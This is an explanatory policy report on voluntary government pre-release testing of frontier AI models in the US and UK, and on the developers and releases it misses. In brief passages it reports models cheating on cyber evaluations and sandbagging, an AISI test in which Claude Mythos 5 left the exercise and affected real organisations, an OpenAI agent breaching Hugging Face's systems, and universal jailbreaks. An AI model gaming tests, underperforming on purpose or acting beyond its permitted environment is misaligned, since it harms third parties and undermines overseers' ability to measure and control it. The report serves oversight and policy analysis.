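# AI developers and model releases that voluntary government testing misses

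## How governments test AI models before release, and how a model can be missed

Government bodies in the United States and Britain test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them, a practice usually called pre-deployment testing. They test what a model can do and how well its safeguards prevent misuse. Companies take part voluntarily, so which models are tested before release depends largely on which companies join, which models they share, and when. Here, a frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability when it is released. A government tester is a state body that runs its own tests instead of reading a company's account of the company's tests.

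### The testers

The UK government tests AI models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), which it set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed on 14 February 2025. By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before release, following an agreement with leading companies at the Bletchley Park summit a few months earlier. In April 2024 it also ran a baseline exercise on publicly available language models, and according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* it still tests models both before and after deployment. Knowing only that AISI tested a model is therefore not enough to tell whether it did so before release.

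The American counterpart has had three names. The Biden administration created it within the Commerce Department as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which he described as "pro-innovation, pro-science" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that some other agencies were still using the old term in December.

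This small office gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and had no permanent head in November 2026, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The security agencies became involved in American testing during 2026. The main one is the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and helps defend classified networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which looks after civilian networks, has a smaller role. In April, Anthropic was holding back its Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. The NSA and CAISI had access to it but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). By May, the spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should do the testing, according to a Washington Post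 story cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, largely favoured the NSA. The agency's director now decides, in consultation with the Commerce Department, which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

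The United States has two testing tracks. CAISSI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leads unclassified tests that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The NSA track is classified and covers only cyber capability. The tracks can overlap, because CAISI's May 2026 agreements with companies also allowed testing in classified settings and let evaluators from across government take part, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

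### What a test consists of

Testing a model requires access to it, but officials use the word "access" loosely. In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) listed what this might mean: using a model through the company's own service, running a version inside a government system, or using it to probe the security of classified networks. An agency could do any of these without testing the model itself.

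NIST noted that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed for testing. The public version of a model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who got past them. Testers examine the safeguards separately, by trying to bypass them as an attacker would. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that such tests on biological misuse, done with Anthropic and OpenAI, had found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. These are ways of prompting that defeat a model's refusals across many topics.

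Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a cyber test in which AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. The cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. AISI ran the exercise 43 times with internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time but no longer is. In nine of those runs, the model went outside the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Harder exercises simulate a whole attack, in which the model must chain many steps together. AISI used both kinds of exercise for *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

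AISI groups its chemical and biological work together. In an October 2026 study, it examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools provides less protection than it seems to.

These tests are imperfect measures of what a model can do, and a model can go through one and still have abilities that the tester never saw. AISI has found that allowing an agent more computing power changes the capability it measures, and it found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It is also working on ways to detect sandbagging, where a model underperforms because it is being tested.

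### One model from training to published weights

Imagine a model called Heron, from an American company that has signed a testing agreement.

Training takes months and produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. Long before training ends, one of these is good enough to write code and run experiments, and the company's engineers start using it. This is called internal deployment, and it is the first point at which Heron reaches users without a government test. The users are only employees, but a model that acts as an agent can reach systems they didn't intend it to. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an agent with loosened cyber safeguards, in an environment that should have been isolated, when the agent breached part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted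 worldwide* (2026) briefly describes the incident. Government testers do sometimes evaluate models this early. CAISI's evaluations up to May 2026 included state-of-the-art models that remained unreleased.

Next, the company gives a checkpoint to one or more of CAISI, AISI and the NSA. Engineers probably keep adjusting Heron while the tester runs its tasks, so the version that ships may differ from the one tested. Something similar happened with Mythos Preview, when AISI received a newer checkpoint after it had published its pre-deployment results. A tester that receives only one checkpoint has to rely on the company's assurance that any later changes were small.

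A model may next go to selected partners. Under the June order, a developer can give the government up to 30 days with a covered frontier model before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that receive the model ahead of general release so that they can, for instance, repair their software. Anthropic had already run such a stage in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public and launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts. If a developer skips the government step and goes straight to partners, outsiders will be using Heron without government testing, even if the public does not yet have access. The number of outsiders is hard to estimate because there are no public criteria for who can be a trusted partner, a gap that the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards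 Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises.

Then Heron goes on general release. The risk at this stage is mostly timing. If a tester gets the model on Monday and the launch is on Thursday, the tester has three days for work that may need weeks.

A couple of months later, the company releases Heron 1.1, with some retraining on code and a new tool that lets it browse the web. The company presents it as an incremental update rather than a new generation, and may see no reason to go back to the tester. It might be right, but version numbers are a marketing decision, and an update that looks modest can add a dangerous skill. Testers have examined updates before. In November 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

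Finally, the company might publish Heron's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Heron would then be an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, including by training it not to refuse requests. The company could not recall the copies. A government could still test Heron after release, as AISI and CAISI have done with other open-weight models, but the results would come too late to delay it. Nextgov/FCW reported that in August 2026 the White House told major developers it would leave open-weight models out of its new voluntary programme.

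Heron's developer had signed a testing agreement. A company that never signed one, at home or abroad, can train a model and release it to the public without any government testing.

### Signed, handed over, tested in time

People who say that government testing "covers" a model may mean that its developer has signed an agreement, that the developer handed over this particular model, or that a tester examined it before users had it. The claims come apart easily, as they do for Heron and a rival:

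| Release | Developer had signed | Developer handed it over | Tested before users had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heron 1, handed over six weeks before launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heron 1.1, an update | Yes | No | No |
| Heron 2, handed over three days before launch | Yes | Yes | Partly, at best |
| A rival's model, with no agreement | No | No | No |

The developer of Heron 1.1 could truthfully say that it works with government testers, even though they did not examine Heron 1.1 before its release. Coverage here means the share of frontier models that a government tester examined before users received them. Signing a testing agreement does not raise that share until testers examine a model under it.

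Anthropic's cooperation with Britain is based on a memorandum that commits it to working with AISI, as Beaumont noted. In September 2026, the company reportedly withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from AISI before release, the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The memorandum did not ensure that the model was tested in Britain. Whether an American agency tested it is a separate question, and perhaps a more important one for British users.

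The American term "covered frontier model" makes the confusion worse, because "covered" describes the model's hacking ability. The NSA can apply the label without the developer's consent. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." A developer may therefore never have submitted a covered frontier model for testing before release.

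### What each kind of evidence can show

The text of an agreement or order can show what a company promised or what officials may do, but not that a model was handed over. Some of these texts are not public. The White House settled its testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

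A system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards, is more specific evidence of testing because it covers one model and may name the government tester. But the company writes the card and chooses what to include. If a card doesn't mention a government test, there may have been no test, or the test may have been confidential. The best evidence is a system card together with a report by the tester, because readers can check each against the other. AISI and the US institute published such a report for OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024.

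That check has weakened in the United States. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) discussed reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and by November the centre had stopped, ABC News reported. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not disclose whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. Since the summer of 2026, the lack of an American report on a model has therefore been very weak evidence that nobody tested it. The lack of a British report is somewhat stronger evidence, because AISI still publishes regularly, though not on every model it examines.

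If a model causes harm before any outside tester has seen it, the incident is indisputable evidence of a gap in testing. But someone has to notice the incident and decide to disclose it, so a company with good monitoring and a habit of candour will look worse than one with neither. Incidents also don't show how many other models went untested without doing anything that anyone noticed. Government tests of released models help a little with this because they can show what a missed model was able to do, but only for models that a tester later examines.

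## What the agreements and orders cover on paper

The documents behind government testing are statements from two international summits, agreements between companies and the American testing centre, one section of an executive order, a framework that the White House has not published, and an accord that six companies signed in September 2026. Under some of these, a developer gives a government its model, while under others the developer checks the model itself or hires somebody to do so.

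### The Bletchley and Seoul undertakings

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, a group of governments and AI companies agreed a statement on safety testing. They accepted that both sides had a part to play in testing the next generation of AI models, before and after deployment, for risks to national security, safety and society. This scope is much wider than that of the American order of 2026. But the statement has no legal force and sets out no procedure. It doesn't specify when a developer should hand over a model, which version to hand over, or what happens after a bad result. The phrase "next generation" also leaves unclear whether updates are covered, since a developer can present almost any release as part of the current generation.

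The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were more detailed and shifted most of the work to the companies. Signatories promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, including any by the government of the country where they have their headquarters.

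An American company could keep every Seoul promise without giving AISI access to its models. Zhipu AI, a Chinese signatory, could keep them using only Chinese evaluators, and any signatory could decide that no government evaluation was appropriate. The pledges also cover models still in training, but the company evaluates those itself.

### The CAISI agreements

The American agreements come closer to promising access. Under the earliest ones, NIST was to receive "major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests and left out some frontier developers.

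Coverage depends on how "major" and "new" are interpreted. The joint evaluation of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests that at least one upgrade qualified, or that Anthropic offered it anyway. A developer could easily read the phrase narrowly.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST announced that it had renegotiated the older partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement does not make clear whether the renegotiated terms still cover "major new models". Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* describes the new agreements as enabling evaluation before release and assessment afterwards. "Enabling" is probably the right word, because the public description covers what CAISI can do with a model once it has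 one, but not which models a company must provide or how early.

### Section 3 of the June order

Much of the June order, Executive Order 14409, is about defending computer systems, but Section 3 deals with new models. It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified benchmark and design a voluntary framework with developers. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA led the work and were required only to consult NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

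The executive order's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) warned in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that it might never become public. State laws in California and New York define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it (more than 10²⁶ operations), which a developer can calculate for itself. Under the order, a developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and Latham & Watkins advised companies whose models have strong cyber capabilities to do so soon after the benchmark was ready. A developer that never asks may not know that it has a model to submit.

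Before making the determination, the NSA's director is to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although its agency NIST has a say in the scheme's overall design. The Federation of American Scientists objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert able to catch an error. It wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models independently, while government agencies keep the final decision.

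The benchmark errors that matter most for coverage are scores that are too low. If a dangerous model scores just below the threshold, the period of government access never begins, and outsiders might learn of the mistake only after the model has done some damage.

The order provides for access to covered frontier models, but the NSA can hardly score a model that it cannot run. Some access must therefore come before scoring, presumably when a developer asks about a model "under development". Section 3 contains no separate terms for that stage.

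Latham & Watkins pointed out that the 30-day period of government access is counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. If the partner stage lasts three weeks, a developer that offers the full 30 days would hand over its model about seven weeks before the public launch, which is a long lead time for this field.

But 30 days is a maximum. Earlier drafts had 90, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The final text sets no minimum, so a developer that gives the government two days still complies. The period is also counted back from a planned release date, and a model that a company means to keep for its own engineers has no such date.

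Section 3 does not require officials who are given access to finish an evaluation within the window, or require the developer to wait for the result.

Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. A company can decline to take part, and the order provides no penalty. The Congressional Research Service listed refusals by major developers among the possible gaps in coverage, along with criteria that are too narrow and reviews that are too short.

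Some critics think the word "voluntary" is misleading. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under section 3, but not under their other powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the public market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this and later steps amount to licensing in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who approaches the subject from the opposite political direction, also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

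If they are right, coverage could be better than the written terms imply, because a company that fears an export ban has a good reason to submit its models for testing. But I expect this pressure to affect mainly American companies that already deal with the US government, and outsiders would have no rule for working out which models were submitted because of it.

### The unpublished August framework

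The government has confirmed little about the framework that section 3 called for beyond its existence. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, it was complete by the deadline. On 4 August officials went through it with staff from a small group of companies. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document, according to the sources in Axios' September *Scoop* (2026), so even the companies have been working largely from memory. Almost everything known about the contents comes from unnamed sources.

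The fullest account is Axios' August *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several unnamed people whom officials or attendees had briefed on the meetings. They said a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They also said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an unnamed source told Fortune the same.

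The June order behind the framework has no closed-source condition, so the framework is narrower on this point. It may cover more kinds of danger, since "national security risks" could include biological weapons as well as hacking. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the risk condition as state-of-the-art cybersecurity capabilities, which would match the order's terms. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the framework's text.

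The exclusion of open-weight models is the best-supported of the reported terms. Axios' sources described it, and Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told the industry that such models were exempt for now but that an extension was under consideration. Joseph Hoefer, of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, discussed the exclusion on the record in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), calling the framework "a pre-release cooperation mechanism" and saying it was never the right tool for the leading Chinese open models.

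According to Axios' sources, the framework also contains an explicit line that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. That wording might allow a company to submit an open-weight model before publishing the weights, but Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could do so.

Officials also encouraged companies to send versions as close to release as possible, the same unnamed sources said. The government then tests something very like the product that people will use, so a developer has less room to change the model afterwards. But this timing is late for internal deployment, because the company's engineers may have been using the model for months by the time it is nearly ready for launch.

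Another reported term deals more directly with internal use. During the 30 days, "employees would be limited from accessing models", which would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, the framework would restrict a company's use of its own unreleased model, which goes further than any of the other instruments. But the word could also mean government employees, which would fit the other reported safeguards equally well. Axios' unnamed sources are the only evidence for this term, and even on Nolan's reading the restriction would last at most a month.

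According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), the review will involve various officials and no single lead agency. The British government did not respond to Axios' request for comment, and it is not known whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. AISI therefore cannot count on the American framework for early access and has to rely on its own dealings with each company.

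Secrecy probably reduces coverage too. Companies that officials did not brief could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* put it, because they cannot read what they would be joining. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework anyway. A coalition letter to the administration, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), made a different case for publication: Congress is trying to write rules for frontier AI and needs to see the ones that already exist. (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit in Washington.)

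### The accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding".

The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

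- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

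That list includes no government tester. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as formal self-regulation, which is fair. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and called it only "a start". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, noted that the six companies already had several of the practices in place. The signatories left open the possibility of later laws or regulations.

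Oversight of the accord passed to the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day window, closing in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members commissioned the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules. Following a directive of 9 October, one vice chair is to build a system for companies to report incidents, but such reports reach the government after something has gone wrong.

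The task force and the six companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. These details come from a White House statement reproduced in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

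The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies set no deadline for the auditors' work. The "key areas" that the new controls must monitor are also not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays Semafor's reporting.

An auditor could still see things that a government tester misses. The accord's controls apply during training, so an auditor might examine a model that a company uses internally and never plans to release. But the company hires the auditor, whose job under the accord is to judge whether the company's controls work, not what an attacker could do with the model. An auditor may also lack the classified information that the NSA can draw on. A model that passed such an audit on the day of its release would still not count as covered by government testing.

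### The five gaps in each instrument

The table shows how each agreement or order treats models that could be missed in each of five ways. "Covered" means the terms apply to such models for those who joined, "excluded" means the terms leave them out, and "unstated" means no public wording or report settles whether the terms apply. "Foreign" means based outside the United States and Britain.

| Instrument | Who examines the model | Non-members | Updates | Internal models | Open weights | Foreign developers |
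|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley statement, 2023 | Governments and companies | Excluded | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Covered |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies, with outside evaluators as appropriate | Excluded | Unstated | Covered | Unstated | Covered |
| CAISI agreements, 2024 and 2026 | CAISI | Excluded | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| June 2026 order, section 3 | NSA and other agencies | Excluded | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
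| August 2026 framework, as reported | Various federal officials | Excluded | Unstated | Unstated | Excluded | Unstated |
| September 2026 accord and December deadlines | Company teams and private auditors | Excluded | Unstated | Covered | Unstated | Unstated |

The column for non-members was almost bound to look this way, because a voluntary arrangement binds only those who accept it. The NSA can label a model without consent, which is a slight exception, but the label does not give the agency early access.

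The lack of a rule for updates is more surprising. Developers release updates constantly, but none of the public terms specify how large a change should prompt another test. The threshold could have been based on the amount of extra training or on a jump in scores on agreed tasks. Both measures are imperfect, but either would give companies and testers something besides the version number on which to base the decision.

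Internal models count as covered in two rows, and in both of them the company examines itself or pays for the examination.

The June order refers to "AI developers" without specifying nationality, so a Chinese company could in theory bring its model to the NSA, but nobody seems to expect this. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that "China doesn't care about that."

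### A threshold that measures only hacking

Section 3 sorts models only by cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at breaking into networks would fall below the threshold even if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen or was good at deceiving the people who supervise it. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift in federal policy away from AI safety, such as whether models reflect human values, and towards security against threats like cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress cites the International AI Safety Report, whose risk categories include chemical and biological misuse and loss of control over AI systems as well as cyberattacks.

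The threshold's cyber benchmark might catch most of the largest general-purpose models that are dangerous in other ways, because a model that is excellent at hacking is usually good at science too. It is much less likely to catch a model trained mainly on biology, or one whose developer deliberately held back its cyber skills but left its other abilities alone. A developer could have good reasons for holding back those skills, and its model could still fall outside the order.

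CAISI also tests for biological and chemical dangers, and its agreements, as far as their public terms show, do not depend on the NSA's threshold. A developer with such an agreement can therefore have a model tested for biological misuse even if the model scores poorly at hacking.

CAISI can test for more kinds of danger than the order covers, but it has no fixed period of access like the order's 30 days, and its budget is small. Its stated priorities also leave out deception and loss of control. The accord's signatories promised to monitor alignment, which is closer to those dangers, but they assigned this to their own staff and auditors. If a developer has no CAISI agreement and its model falls below the NSA's threshold, neither American track provides for a test before release, even if the model has dangerous biological skills.

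## Which developers signed, when, and what they had already released

The American testing centre has announced agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. Between those dates, Google and xAI each released models that were among the best in the world. Meta had no agreement by the summer of 2026, although it said it wanted one.

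### The two American rounds

OpenAI and Anthropic had already released frontier models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when they signed with the US AI Safety Institute. Strictly speaking, even these first signatories joined late, though the institute was less than a year old. NIST planned for the institute to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

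NIST also tied those agreements to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In May 2026 a spokesperson described the agreements as still "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

There is little public record of who has signed. About a week after the May announcement, its page disappeared from the Commerce Department's website without explanation. The agreements still seem to be in effect, since The Next Web (2026) counted Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as participants in late June.

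A developer could share a model before signing anything. NIST said the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but did not break them down by developer, so some may have involved Google or xAI models. The dates below show when each company made a public arrangement, which is probably the best available guide to when regular access began.

| Developer | Agreement with the US centre | Wait after August 2024 | Main models released during the wait |
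|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | August 2024 | None | None |
| Google DeepMind | 5 May 2026 | 20 months | Gemini 2.0, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro |
| Microsoft | 5 May 2026 | 20 months | Phi-4, MAI-1-preview |
| xAI | 5 May 2026 | 20 months | Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 |
| Meta | No public announcement | 27 months by December 2026 | Llama 4, Muse Spark and its updates |
| Amazon | No public announcement | 27 months by December 2026 | Nova Pro, Nova Premier, Nova 2 |
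| Nvidia | No public announcement | 27 months by December 2026 | Nemotron 3 |

The three companies that joined in May 2026 were Google, Microsoft and xAI. The testers had missed much more from Google and xAI, which were competing for first place, than from Microsoft. Microsoft's own models were some way behind the leaders, and its flagship products ran mostly on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's agreement covered.

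### Grok 4

Elon Musk's company xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 but had no agreement with the American centre when it released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which had early access, ranked the model first on its overall index, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google.

At least two outside groups had access to Grok 4 before the public did. The other was the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that sets abstract puzzles for AI systems. xAI contacted the foundation about a day before the launch, and the foundation reported that the model solved about 16% of its harder puzzle set, nearly double the previous best for a commercial model. Both groups were testing the model's intelligence, not whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a network.

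xAI published no system card at launch, and researchers at rival companies criticised it for that. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission reckless. The evaluation nonprofit METR tested the model later in July and estimated that it could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person just under two hours. xAI's own card followed on 20 August, six weeks after the release, with the company's results on biology, chemistry and hacking.

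Neither government tester has published a pre-release test of Grok 4. A private test is possible, but xAI did not mention one when critics were asking about safety testing, although it had an obvious reason to do so.

Five days after the launch, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Two of the four had no testing agreement with the Commerce Department's centre. A government buyer may run its own checks before using a model, but those checks come after the model's public release and assess whether it suits the buyer.

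xAI signed its agreement nearly ten months after releasing Grok 4. By then the company had replaced the model with newer ones, so the agreement's provision for testing after release was of little use for Grok 4. Signing earlier might not have been enough to get Grok 4 tested either, because the terms only loosely specify which models a company must provide. But it would at least have given the centre a standing reason to ask for the model and made a refusal easier to notice.

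### Meta

As of 24 June 2026, Meta had not yet signed a testing agreement, though OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had. Meta spokesman Francis Brennan said, "we hope to sign the agreement soon", according to Quartz (2026). A Commerce Department spokesman confirmed only that the centre talks to companies about voluntary agreements. Quartz and The Next Web, which covered the story the same day, both relied on the same New York Times report, so they are not independent sources. They are still good evidence of Meta's position in June because the information came from its spokesman.

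Neither Meta nor the Commerce Department appears to have announced a signature since. Meta may have signed without an announcement, since the centre became much less public during 2026 and a company that has told the press it will sign has no strong reason to issue a second statement. But Meta has released at least two models since Brennan's statement that it would sign "soon". Muse Spark 1.1 came out 15 days after the statement, and Muse Spark 1.3 ten weeks after it.

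Meta does appear on several other lists that are easy to confuse with a testing agreement. NIST (2024) listed Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as members of a consortium that advised the US AI Safety Institute. The New York Public Library and Mastercard were also members. Joining did not involve handing over a model.

Meta also attended the White House meeting of 4 August 2026 on the new framework, along with Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies (Fortune, 2026). Reports differ on what the attendees agreed to. Fortune wrote that day that the companies "may choose to participate". Two days later, Nolan wrote that the attendees had agreed to the proposed arrangement. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, likewise named Meta and Nvidia among the companies taking part.

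If the later accounts are right, Meta has agreed in principle to let officials review some of its models. It would still lack the broader arrangement that its rivals have with the testing centre, and attending a briefing does not show that the company has handed over a model.

The third list is the September accord, whose signatories include Meta and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). A company can carry out everything in the accord without a government tester.

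How much the testers missed at Meta depends on the year. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and published its weights, but the model disappointed many developers. A year later, Meta released Muse Spark, built by its new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and kept the weights private. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Meta said it had matched the abilities of Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power. This is Meta's own claim, but it suggests that the company was catching up quickly while it remained outside the testing agreements.

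Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is the best public evidence on the model's risks. Meta found that, without safeguards, the model reached the company's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological dangers, at which a model could substantially contribute to a catastrophe. Meta could not rule out that the model also reached this threshold for hacking. It concluded that its safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and released the model on 9 July. A small set of outside users already had access before that date.

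Meta's scores also show why its absence from the CAISI agreements matters separately from the NSA's programme. They compare Muse Spark 1.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5:

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Virology knowledge | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| ProtocolQA | Understanding of laboratory protocols | 88.0 | 78.2 |
| BioDesign Tools | Use of biological design software | 55.2 | 67.4 |
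| CyberGym | Reproducing known software flaws | 59.0 | 81.8 |
| ExploitGym | Exploiting software flaws | 0.8 | 14.8 |

Muse Spark 1.1 roughly matched GPT-5.5 on virology, did better on laboratory protocols and worse on design tools. It was far behind in hacking. A threshold based on hacking alone could therefore miss this model, even though CAISI would have had plenty to examine in a biological test.

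Meta used outside evaluators. Its report has sections on third-party red teaming, in which outsiders attack a model to find weaknesses, and Nolan reported that the private security company Irregular had run a cyber evaluation. The report's contents page lists no government test. The report could still mention one in passing, but a company trying to show that it was careful would probably have given a government test its own heading.

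Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September but held back the most powerful reasoning mode until it had finished more safety tests, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (Meta, 2026). Meta was evidently willing to delay part of a product for testing, so a short government test would not have been an unusual burden, at least on that occasion.

### Amazon, Nvidia and newer laboratories

Amazon has released its Nova models since December 2024 but was not included in either round of agreements with the American centre. It signed the Seoul commitments but not the September 2026 accord. The Nova models have generally trailed the leading models, so the testers probably missed less with Amazon than with Google or xAI. Amazon also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and any test under Anthropic's agreement would also cover the models those customers use.

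Nvidia, best known for chips, also develops the Nemotron models and publishes their weights. It attended the August meeting and signed the accord in September. Under the reported terms of the August framework, the review would not cover Nvidia's open-weight models, so the company could take part in everything the White House has offered without having any model tested.

The announced agreements do not include two younger American laboratories: Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI staff, and Reflection AI, which set out to build open-weight models. New companies also keep appearing. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three senior colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate scientific and engineering research. Google's agreement with the centre does not cover the new company. Its founders know how to build a frontier model, though the company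 may not do so for years, if ever.

### Who may take part

Smaller developers complain that they cannot tell whether the government's offer is open to them. One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. That is hard to reconcile with Fortune's report that various smaller companies attended on the same day, unless officials held more than one session. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute objected that outsiders had "no visibility" into which organisations were helping to shape the framework.

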